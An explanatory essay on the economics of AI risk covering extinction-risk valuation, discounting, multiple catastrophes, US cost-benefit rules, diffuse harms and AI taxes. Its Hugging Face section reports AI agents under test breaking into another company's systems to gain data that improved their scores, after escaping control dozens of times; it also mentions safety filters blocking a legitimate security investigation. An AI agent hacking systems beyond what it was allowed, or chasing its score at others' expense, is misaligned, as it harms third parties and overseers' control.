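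Chevalier offers other explanations that bear directly on AI. Countries may hope to benefit from each other's spending. Jones's method also treats extinction as equal to the sum of the individual deaths, and people may not see it that way. Despite these doubts, she agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. Her evidence mainly suggests that governments are unlikely to spend anything close to what his model implies.

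### Cheaper ways to save lives

A government that spends its citizens' money to protect them can reasonably value each life saved by AI safety spending at $10 million, just as it does for road safety. That figure is based on what Americans would give up for their own safety. It is not comparable to the price of saving somebody else, which is roughly $5,000 a life for some health charities in poor countries. At that price, $10 million could save 2,000 people.

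The objection is much stronger for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. If charities can save a life for $5,000, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save the same number on average, out of a world population of 8 billion, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000. That is about 85 times the reduction that would justify the same spending on behalf of Americans alone. The comparison works only for limited sums, since charities would run out of ways to save lives for $5,000 each long before they had spent 1% of US GDP.

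### Would a superintelligence harm people?

The economist Joshua Gans doubts the premise of these calculations. When Jones presented the paper, many people in the audience feared that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone to protect itself. Gans replies that AI is so valuable to people that they are not slowing it down. For the same reason, they would not want to switch off a superintelligence, so it would have no need to attack them. He thinks such an attack becomes plausible only if AI is no longer economically valuable. The 2025 paper *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* similarly criticizes Jones and others for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without studying its incentives to harm or help them.

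Gans has a good answer to the story about self-defence, but AI could also cause a catastrophe for other reasons. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, an AI that is neither hostile to people nor afraid of them pursues a goal that requires more and more energy and materials. People die because they need the same resources, and how much they valued the AI makes no difference.

Jones also counts deliberate misuse, such as someone using AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox. Gans agrees that malicious people could do serious harm with AI long before a superintelligence exists, and he wants this danger to get more attention. But he objects that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically. If he is right, the cost of safety is mainly the value of the AI that people would go without, and Jones's model omits that cost.

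## Extreme losses, distant benefits and official cost-benefit rules

Jones's estimates change a great deal when he varies the risk or the effectiveness of the spending. They also depend on choices of method: how bad to assume the worst outcome can be, whether to assess AI separately from other disasters, how heavily to discount later benefits, and whether to count people not yet born. Economists studying climate change argued over most of these choices, and their disagreements also apply to AI.

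### When the expected loss has no limit

An extreme outcome usually adds little to an expected loss because it is unlikely, but Weitzman (2009) showed that there are exceptions in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His "dismal theorem" concerns what society should pay today for one guaranteed extra dollar in an uncertain future. A dollar is worth more to people who have become poor. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. If η is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

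Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster could halve consumption any number of times. With a thin tail, the chance of one halving is 1 in 10, and each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. With a fat tail, the chance of one halving is 1 in 3, and each further halving is a third as likely as the one before.

| Times consumption halves | Value of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability × value | Fat tail: probability × value |
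|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $4 | $0.40 | $1.33 |
| **2** | $16 | $0.16 | $1.78 |
| **3** | $64 | $0.06 | $2.37 |
| **10** | about $1 million | $0.0001 | $17.76 |

With the thin tail, the guaranteed dollar is worth about $1.56 today, counting the cases in which nothing goes wrong. With the fat tail, each halving adds more to the total than the previous one, so the total has no limit. In theory, society should give up almost everything it has now to be slightly better off in that future.

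Weitzman's fat tail comes from ignorance about how variable the future is. People estimate that variability from a limited number of past observations, which cannot rule out that the future will be far more variable than the past. Once the calculation allows for this possibility, the total is infinite for any η above zero. Weitzman was writing about the climate, but his description fits AI at least as well, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to infer how bad one could be.

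William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman was right to stress the choice of probability distribution, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that the theorem depends on both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The distribution's tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

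A lower limit on consumption breaks the second condition. If consumption in the fat-tailed example cannot fall below about a thousandth of today's level, the guaranteed dollar is worth about $76. If the limit is about a millionth, it is worth roughly $1,400. No data could show which limit is right, yet the choice changes the answer almost twentyfold. Weitzman ties the limit to how much people value survival, so the total also rises with that value. He replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), but his practical point holds without an infinite value, because the finite result still depends heavily on the limit.

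Calculations of extinction risk usually include such a bound. If each American life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones uses, all of them together are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is worth $3.4 billion. The bound rules out unlimited spending on remote dangers. But the $10 million comes from choices about small personal risks. If people would demand ten times as much per unit of risk to accept a large chance that everyone dies, avoiding that outcome would be worth ten times what this calculation gives.

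### Several catastrophes at once

Most estimates treat AI as if it were the only danger, which can mislead. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that if society faces five possible catastrophes, it may be best to avert only three, even if averting each would be worth its cost when considered alone.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless society acts. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would cut it to a quarter. Averting one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. With η equal to 2 and no discounting, society would be willing to give up 40% to avert either catastrophe while the other remained, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. Welfare is negative in this model, and a number closer to zero is better:

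| | Welfare |
|---|---|
| **Avert neither catastrophe** | −5.00 |
| **Avert one** | −4.62 |
| **Avert both** | −4.73 |

Society would give up only 60% of its consumption to avert both catastrophes, much less than twice the 40% it would give up to avert one. A further sacrifice hurts more when people have already given up a third of their consumption. Averting one catastrophe also makes the future richer, which reduces the value of protecting it from the other.

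Martin and Pindyck turn this into a general rule for catastrophes that can strike repeatedly and at random. Let w be the share of consumption that society would give up for ever to avert a catastrophe, and τ the share that averting it would actually cost. For η greater than 1, they convert both into utility:

Benefit: B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

Cost: K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of:

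(1 + sum of the benefits B) / (product of all the terms 1 + K)

Benefits add up while costs multiply, so each project makes the next harder to justify. If society is certain to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only when:

B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

In one example, η is 3. Society would give up 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe, which would cost 20%, and 20% to avert the second, which would cost 10%. B₁ is then 5.25, so the second project needs a benefit-cost ratio above 6.25, but its ratio is about 2.4. The second project looks clearly worthwhile on its own, but after the first it is worth doing only if it costs less than about 4% of consumption.

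Dealing with the worst danger first and then considering the others can also lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck construct a case in which the best single project is to avert catastrophe 1, but the best plan overall is to avert catastrophes 2 and 3 and leave catastrophe 1 alone. Judging projects one at a time can also mislead when the projects are small, if there are enough of them. With many identical dangers, where averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 if η is 2 and only 6 if η is 4.

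For AI safety, this mostly affects proposals on the scale of Jones's, which would take several per cent of GDP. A research programme costing a few billion dollars hardly changes how rich people are. But its benefit still depends on what society does about pandemics and nuclear war, so adding up separate estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war would overstate how much society should pay. Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that make people poorer without killing them, so the rule doesn't directly apply to extinction.

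### Benefits that arrive decades later

The discount rate can matter more than anything else when the harm is far away. This is what it would be worth today to avoid a certain loss of $1 trillion:

| Discount rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | $905 billion | $608 billion |
| **3%** | $744 billion | $228 billion |
| **7%** | $508 billion | $34 billion |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 1% raises the present value of a loss 50 years away eighteenfold, but doesn't quite double that of a loss 10 years away. The dispute over discounting therefore matters to people who expect dangerous AI around 2075, but those who expect it within a decade can largely ignore the dispute.

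Two of these rates, 3% and 7%, have a long history in US policy. The American Action Forum, a think tank, explains in *Comments for the Record* that 3% represents the "social rate of time preference" and 7% the average pre-tax return on private capital. The argument for 7% is that money spent on a public project could have earned that much if invested privately. The argument for 3% is that people pay for public projects mainly by consuming less, and they will postpone consumption for a lower return than businesses earn on capital.

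Investors often want annual returns above 7%, partly to make up for projects that fail. At a 15% discount rate, avoiding a $1 trillion loss in 50 years is worth about $0.9 billion today, even if the investor could collect the whole benefit. A company that discounts at this rate has almost no financial reason to prevent harms 50 years away.

Economists often build a social rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

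r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is how much people prefer the present simply because it is the present, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Later dollars count for less if people will be richer by then. With ρ at 1%, η at 1.5 and g at 1.3%, the discount rate is about 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 46%, and money arriving only ten years later would be almost worthless today.

Safety still matters when growth is fast, because safety spending pays off in the futures that would otherwise go badly. If a disaster made consumption shrink by 2% a year, the same formula would give a discount rate of −2%, and a later dollar would be worth more than a present one. Fire insurance is worth buying for the same reason, even though it loses money on average. Weitzman's 2009 paper concludes that fat-tailed uncertainty can easily outweigh the effect of discounting in climate policy.

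Future lives should also be discounted at a lower rate than money, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. If the value of a statistical life grows by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate reduces the present value of saving a life by only about 2% for each year in the future.

### The value of waiting

Delaying a useful technology normally costs money, but the delay can be worth more than it costs if a mistake would be irreversible and people would learn in the meantime whether the technology is dangerous.

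Suppose a new AI system would bring $5 trillion in benefits if it is safe. There is a 5% chance that it is not, in which case it brings no benefits and causes a permanent loss of $40 trillion. A year of testing would show whether it is safe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × $5 trillion − 0.05 × $40 trillion, or $2.75 trillion. If the developer waits a year and releases it only if it proves safe, the expected value is about $4.6 trillion at a 3% discount rate, nearly $1.9 trillion more than releasing it now.

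If the harm is reversible, so that a bad release could be withdrawn at a total cost of $1 trillion, immediate release is worth $4.7 trillion, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also a poor choice if the year of testing reveals nothing, because the developer faces the same risk a year later.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a richer version of this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful, and sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. The longer it goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that the technology is safe. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

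Their most surprising result is that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption, because a mistake would do more harm. Private companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for the whole economy helps but generally does not fully correct their pace, since the danger differs between sectors. A regulator might, for example, allow a new system in video games well before allowing it in power stations.

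This argument for slowing deployment depends on how people discover problems with the technology. If they can do so only by using it widely, society learns little from holding it back. A limited release in low-risk sectors would then be more useful than a complete pause.

### Counting only Americans

Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from existing. Some philosophers think the second loss is much larger. Carl Shulman, who helped build the 2016 race model, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments need not settle this question. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more than governments do now.

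They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To estimate the chance of one over the next century, they combine three of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The first two strictly refer to existential catastrophe. Together the three estimates give at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American's chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

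Their proposed programme covers all three dangers and would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they choose cautious values for everything else:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| **Reduction in each American's risk of death** | at least 0.055 percentage points |
| **American lives saved on average, out of 330 million** | 181,500 |
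| **Value at $7 million per life** | $1.27 trillion |
| **Value today if the benefit comes in ten years, at 7%** | $646 billion |
| **Part that goes to Americans alive today** | $517 billion |
| **Cost** | $400 billion |

The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

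The calculation compares the whole ten-year cost with the whole benefit, so it avoids the mismatch of years in Jones's model. But it shares that model's main weakness, which is that nobody has measured how much the spending would achieve. To support the 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and many readers will agree, but it is a judgement about plausibility and not evidence from any programme.

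The figures are also weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Of Shulman and Thornley's $319.6 billion in itemised costs, nearly $300 billion is for biological threats, including a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A critic could accept that the whole programme is worthwhile and still doubt the AI part. On the same cautious assumptions, though, spending $10 billion on AI would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000, a much smaller reduction than the whole programme would need.

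The programme's benefits are smaller relative to its cost when health is valued in quality-adjusted life-years, a measure medical researchers often use. One unit is a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per unit, the benefits are about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the older US benchmark of $50,000, they would be about half the cost, although Shulman and Thornley think many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

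They also set limits on what the method can justify. On their cautious figures, an intervention that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. A group of countries could reasonably share the cost, since their citizens would benefit as well. Refuges in which a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation would fail the cost-benefit test, because they would save hardly anyone now alive.

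Governments could still pay for refuges if citizens wanted them for moral reasons. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. The US Department of Justice used similar reasoning when it assessed a rule on access to buildings, noting that even a few cents from each person who did not use a wheelchair would help to justify the cost.

### Counting future generations

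The longtermist case starts from the number of people who might live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with 10 billion people in each century, there will be 100 trillion future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 of them on average. At the current US figure of $14.2 million per statistical life, those lives are worth $1.4 trillion. If only present Americans count, the same reduction is worth less than $5 million.

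This result depends on how the analyst treats time as well as on who counts. At a discount rate of 1.1%, a life valued at $14.2 million a thousand years from now is worth about $250 today, and at 3% it is worth a tiny fraction of a cent. Many philosophers argue that a person's life doesn't matter less because it comes later. Economists who accept this may still discount money, on the grounds that people in the future will be richer or may not be there to spend it.

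Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument justifies too much. A government that followed it consistently would raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technologies in return for minute reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley also think this approach would achieve little more safety than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures are justified under both and later measures have less risk left to remove.

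They illustrate this with a pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's prospects, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the other then removes only 0.25. The argument is convincing for similar measures aimed at one danger, but less so for AI if the cheap measures don't solve the main technical problem and only a very expensive effort would.

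The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the longtermist calculation from within. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he analyses a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has a value of v, and the risk of extinction is r in each century. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) / r

If people lower this century's risk by an amount d, and later risks stay the same, they gain:

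d × v / r

A higher r makes the gain smaller, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. If r is 20%, lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth exactly one century, whatever r is. So someone who believes that existential risk is high and will stay high has less reason to think reducing it today has astronomical value.

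Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.01% in every later one, the same reduction of 0.1 points is worth ten centuries, 2,000 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20%. The case for astronomical value therefore needs a reason to expect that humanity will soon become very safe and stay that way. Some people hope that well-behaved advanced AI would bring this about, but that claim needs its own evidence.

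Even without the reply, the benefit is large, since 0.005 centuries with 10 billion people in each century is equivalent to 50 million lives. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that future generations outweigh every other concern, but it does not show that AI safety is a poor investment. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's result, which counts only the next ten years and mostly people already alive.

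Thorstad seems to disagree with Martin and Pindyck about how background risk affects the value of averting one catastrophe. In Thorstad's model, other dangers lower that value because they would leave no survivors, and so less future to protect. In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers raise it because they would leave the survivors poor, which makes protecting what remains more important. An analyst who includes both kinds of danger can't tell in advance whether the estimate will rise or fall.

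### What US agencies do

US agencies have to analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations. Ronald Reagan introduced the requirement in 1981, and Bill Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 still governs how agencies make rules. The order tells agencies to include costs and benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider", as quoted by former EPA official Janet McCabe in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026). An agency could therefore include an AI catastrophe in its reasoning without assigning it a dollar value.

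The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The version now in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, and President Trump's Executive Order 14192 reinstated it in 2025, as the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a research group, describes in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

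| | 2003 version, now in force | 2023 version, revoked |
|---|---|---|
| **Main discount rates** | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| **Effects in the distant future** | A lower rate is allowed as an additional test | The rate falls gradually to 1.1% |
| **$1 trillion loss avoided in 50 years** | $228 billion or $34 billion | $372 billion |

The law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains that the 2023 version dropped the 7% rate to reflect advances in economic research, and that its 1.1% rate applied to effects from 2164 onwards. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the experts the government consulted, reports that most of them thought the new approach to discounting was ill-advised. Another of those experts is more favourable, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026).

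Under the 2003 version, an analyst has to show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, so a rule to prevent a distant AI disaster might pass at one rate and fail at the other. Shulman and Thornley's programme would pass at both, because its benefits arrive within ten years. Those benefits total $1.27 trillion before discounting, and are worth $945 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%.

A separate document, Circular A-94, covers public spending, which would include a research programme on AI safety. In April 2025, OMB's director revoked the 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 version, which uses 7% as its main discount rate (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB also publishes discount rates every year that follow market interest rates, and some economists read market interest rates as evidence of what investors expect from AI. In its latest memorandum,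 OMB (2026) says its annual rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and don't apply to regulation or to the benefits of public investment.

Executive Order 14192 adds a further obstacle for any new safety rule. It requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new costs. OIRA, the part of OMB that reviews regulations, discounts these costs and savings at 7%. In *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, it gives the example of an ongoing $200 million cost beginning in 2025, which it records as $187 million. The accounts include costs and savings but not benefits, so a safety rule with benefits ten times its cost would still count as a burden.

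Agencies differ much less on the value of a life. For 2021, Shulman and Thornley list $11.8 million at the Department of Transportation, about $12.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services and about $12.2 million at the EPA. Their 181,500 lives are worth $1.3 trillion at Transportation's current $14.2 million, even with a 7% discount rate, which is twice their cautious estimate. Using a different agency's figure would change a valuation of AI risk by a few per cent, while changing the discount rate or the assumed effect of the spending could change it many times over.

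A government can also stop putting a money value on some benefits. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer price the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone while it considers other methods. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency argued that its old figures had seemed more certain than they were. It will still estimate how much pollution a rule prevents. McCabe objects that officials will have no clear way to compare costs with health benefits. If decades of air pollution studies are too uncertain to support a dollar figure, an estimate of AI risk based on expert opinion would be unlikely to support one either.

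US AI policy has also given agencies fewer occasions to make such an estimate, because the requirement applies when an agency proposes a major regulation, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a 2022 Senate bill, called for a committee of federal agencies and a detailed assessment of the risks, including experts' estimates. Such an assessment could provide the probability needed for a valuation.

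## Damage estimates and surveys for diffuse harms

Most of the calculations so far concern a single enormous loss, but AI also causes small harms. A chatbot misstates a refund rule, a search summary repeats a false claim about a medicine, a fraudster uses a model to make a fake online shop more convincing, and a programmer pastes in generated code with a security hole. The yearly total may be large, but investors and governments tend to leave it out of their calculations.

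Investors can overlook these harms because few victims sue, and governments have no reliable count of them. Disasters usually lead to inquiries that produce data, but many small errors rarely do. A single harm can also have several causes. A person may start a false story about a local election, a model may rewrite it, and a social network's recommendations may spread it to readers. Insecure code can sit in a program for years, and the company that eventually gets hacked may not know that a model wrote the faulty lines.

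### When 50 million people lose $20

Suppose an AI shopping assistant gives bad advice that costs 50 million people $20 each over a year. Together they lose $1 billion. With invented but fairly generous assumptions, this is what the company that runs the assistant can expect to pay:

| | Assumption | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Refunds** | 2% of victims notice and get their $20 back | $20 million |
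| **Lost customers** | 250,000 people leave, each worth $30 in profit | $7.5 million |
| **Class action** | 10% chance of a $100 million settlement | $10 million |
| **Fine** | 5% chance of a $100 million fine | $5 million |
| **Total** | | $42.5 million |

The company bears about 4% of the harm. Better testing that costs $100 million and prevents half the errors would save customers $500 million but save the company only about $21 million, so the company won't pay for it. The company would have to bear at least 20% of the harm for the testing to pay for itself.

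Class actions are meant to solve this problem by combining claims that are too small to bring separately. But even if the $100 million settlement were certain, the company would bear only 13% of the harm. Many US consumer contracts also bar customers from joining class actions. If the victims aren't customers, the company owes no refunds and loses no sales, so its share of the harm drops to 1.5%.

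Competition may not help much either. In Tsoy's model of routine errors, accidents cost the businesses that use AI money, so they have a reason to want safer AI. The losses from diffuse harms fall on households, which mostly don't notice them. Because households bear these losses, a fund that owns shares in every listed company would also have little reason to object.

### Counting incidents and their costs

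The most direct way to value a diffuse harm is to count the incidents, multiply by their average cost and keep only the part that AI caused:

Damage = number of incidents × average cost × share caused by AI

Fraud has the best data. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public, and its 2025 figures are the first to separate out AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints with total losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2%) referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million (about 4% of the total).

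The average loss in an AI-related complaint was therefore about $40,000, against $21,000 for all complaints. iTnews reports in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* that $632 million of the AI total came from investment scams, which tend to involve large sums, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes fraud twice as costly. The average also depends on who files complaints. Someone who loses $20 to a fake shop rarely reports it to the FBI, so these figures mostly measure large individual losses and miss the diffuse ones.

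SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI says the figure may be understated, and AARP, the US association for older people, notes that much fraud goes unreported. Victims may also not realise that a model wrote the message that fooled them.

But the FBI's figure could also overstate the damage AI causes, because it counts all the money lost in cases where somebody mentioned AI, rather than only the extra money lost because AI exists. A victim might mention AI because a fake fund advertised an AI trading system, even if the fraudsters never used one. Some scams that did use AI would have worked without it.

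Two sets of hypothetical assumptions, applied to the same official figure, give damage estimates that differ by a factor of 25. If victims report only a tenth of their AI-related losses, and half of those losses would not have happened without AI, the damage is about $4.5 billion. If victims report half of their losses, and only a tenth would not have happened without AI, the damage is about $180 million.

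Data on other diffuse harms is even scarcer. The FBI's *IC3 brochure* lists the ten costliest types of crime, from investment fraud at $8.6 billion to card and check fraud at $282 million. None covers bad advice or misinformation, most of which is not a crime. Losses from insecure code might appear under data breaches, which cost $435 million, but victims can rarely tell how the faulty code was written.

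Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover a wider range of harms, but they rely heavily on news reports and so favour striking events over common ones. They are much more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. They also generally don't estimate the cost of the harms they describe.

Better studies are possible for some of these harms. Researchers could compare companies that adopted AI coding assistants with similar companies that didn't, count the security holes in each group's software, and multiply the difference by the average cost of repairing one. For misinformation, the same method would show how many more people hold a false belief, but researchers would still need to put a price on that belief. They might be able to do this for a false belief about a medicine by measuring the medical costs, but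 there is no obvious way to price a false belief about an election.

### A tax per unit of use

Climate economists can estimate the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide instead of adding up every loss. This estimate is called the social cost of carbon. They run a model of the climate and the economy, run it again with slightly higher emissions, and convert the difference into dollars at today's value. A tax equal to that amount, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes polluters pay for the harm they cause.

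Several proposals would tax AI by the unit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions from AI, and on the number of calculations a company performs. It also discusses a "token tax" that the economists Korinek and Lockwood proposed in 2025. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them, so they would be easy to tax. The token tax is meant to raise revenue and discourage waste, and it doesn't require an estimate of the harm each token does.

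AI has no widely used equivalent of the social cost of carbon, mainly because no unit of AI use does a consistent amount of damage. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, whereas a million tokens might help a student with algebra or help a criminal write 5,000 fraudulent emails.

Suppose that AI services process a quadrillion tokens a year and cause $1 billion in diffuse harm. The average harm is $1 per million tokens, and a government taxes providers at that rate. There are two providers of equal size. The safer one causes $0.20 of harm per million tokens and the other causes $1.80, but both pay $1 per million tokens in tax. If the second provider spends money to become as safe as the first, its tax bill stays the same. The tax raises the price of AI, so people use less of it, but it gives neither provider a reason to make its model safer.

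A government could set a lower tax on models that make fewer errors in tests. That would restore the incentive only if the tests predicted how much harm a model does in use, but developers would have a strong reason to train their models to pass them. The government would also need the missing damage estimates to set the $1 figure.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) note that such taxes can also redistribute gains and losses or pay for regulators. Neither purpose needs an exact damage figure. They discuss problems such as the difficulty of measurement and companies moving the taxed activity elsewhere, and conclude that a tax has to suit the particular harm. For diffuse harms, paying for regulators may be the most practical use of a tax, since a regulator could collect the data that a corrective tax would need.

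### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. According to a lawsuit described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk cyber activity, and about 700 agents joined the attack to get data that would improve their scores. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

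This should be an easier harm to value than most. The main victim is a single company, the cause is known, and the victim recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Even so, most of the costs have no published figure:

| Cost | Who bore it | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Searching records to find out what happened** | OpenAI | $4 million to $15 million |
| **Rebuilding systems, replacing credentials and hiring investigators** | Hugging Face | None in its disclosure |
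| **Replacing access tokens and checking accounts** | Hugging Face's users | None found |
| **Intrusions into other services** | The owners of those services | None found |

The only figure is for OpenAI, the company that caused the breach. OpenAI said that its investigation used 3 million hours of processor time. Three outside experts valued this time for Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), and she considers about $7 million a safe bet. She points out that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its research budget instead of buying more. That would still be a cost, because the research did not happen. The work that OpenAI later paused is a cost for the same reason.

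Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and had teams working around the clock. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from malicious software.

Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to review recent activity on their accounts. The time this took is a diffuse cost, because each user lost too little to bill OpenAI for it. If a million users (an invented number) each spent ten minutes on it and their time is worth $30 an hour, they lost $5 million in total, which is close to the estimate for OpenAI's investigation.

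The breach also showed that safety measures can hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a freely available model instead. An estimate of a filter's value should subtract the value of the legitimate work it prevents, a loss that is also spread over many users.

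TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to develop better cyber defences. This was a request, not an estimate of the damage. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing power at a 70% margin, so if Delangue meant the price that customers pay, supplying it would cost OpenAI about $30 million.

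Delangue said that Hugging Face, with about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the wish to fight a long court case, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). If a well-known technology company finds it too expensive to sue a large AI developer, a person who has lost $20 will too.

Other parties did sue. In September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a court to bar OpenAI from accessing computer systems without permission. The group isn't seeking damages, so the case won't produce an estimate of the harm. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

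California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from what the state calls risky conduct. The amount would be based on what OpenAI gained, which could be far more or far less than what others lost. The profit a company makes from testing an unreleased model is also hard to determine.

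The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, as IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The total would depend on how the court counts violations, not on how much harm the breach did. The complaint says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that does not mean 80 successful attacks. The penalties would come to $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, and $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the breach.

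California also claims in its suit that unsafe testing could cost companies, public bodies and people online more than society gains from it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This cost-benefit argument includes no numbers, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

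### Asking people what they would pay

If a harm has no market price and there is no usable count of the damage, an economist can ask people what they would pay to avoid it, a method called contingent valuation. The survey describes a specific improvement and a way of paying for it, such as a tax. Each person sees one randomly chosen price and says whether they would vote for the measure at that price.

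Suppose a survey offers an independent agency that tests AI products for everyday errors, and gets these invented results:

| Yearly tax per household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| **$10** | 70% |
| **$50** | 50% |
| **$100** | 30% |
| **$200** | 10% |

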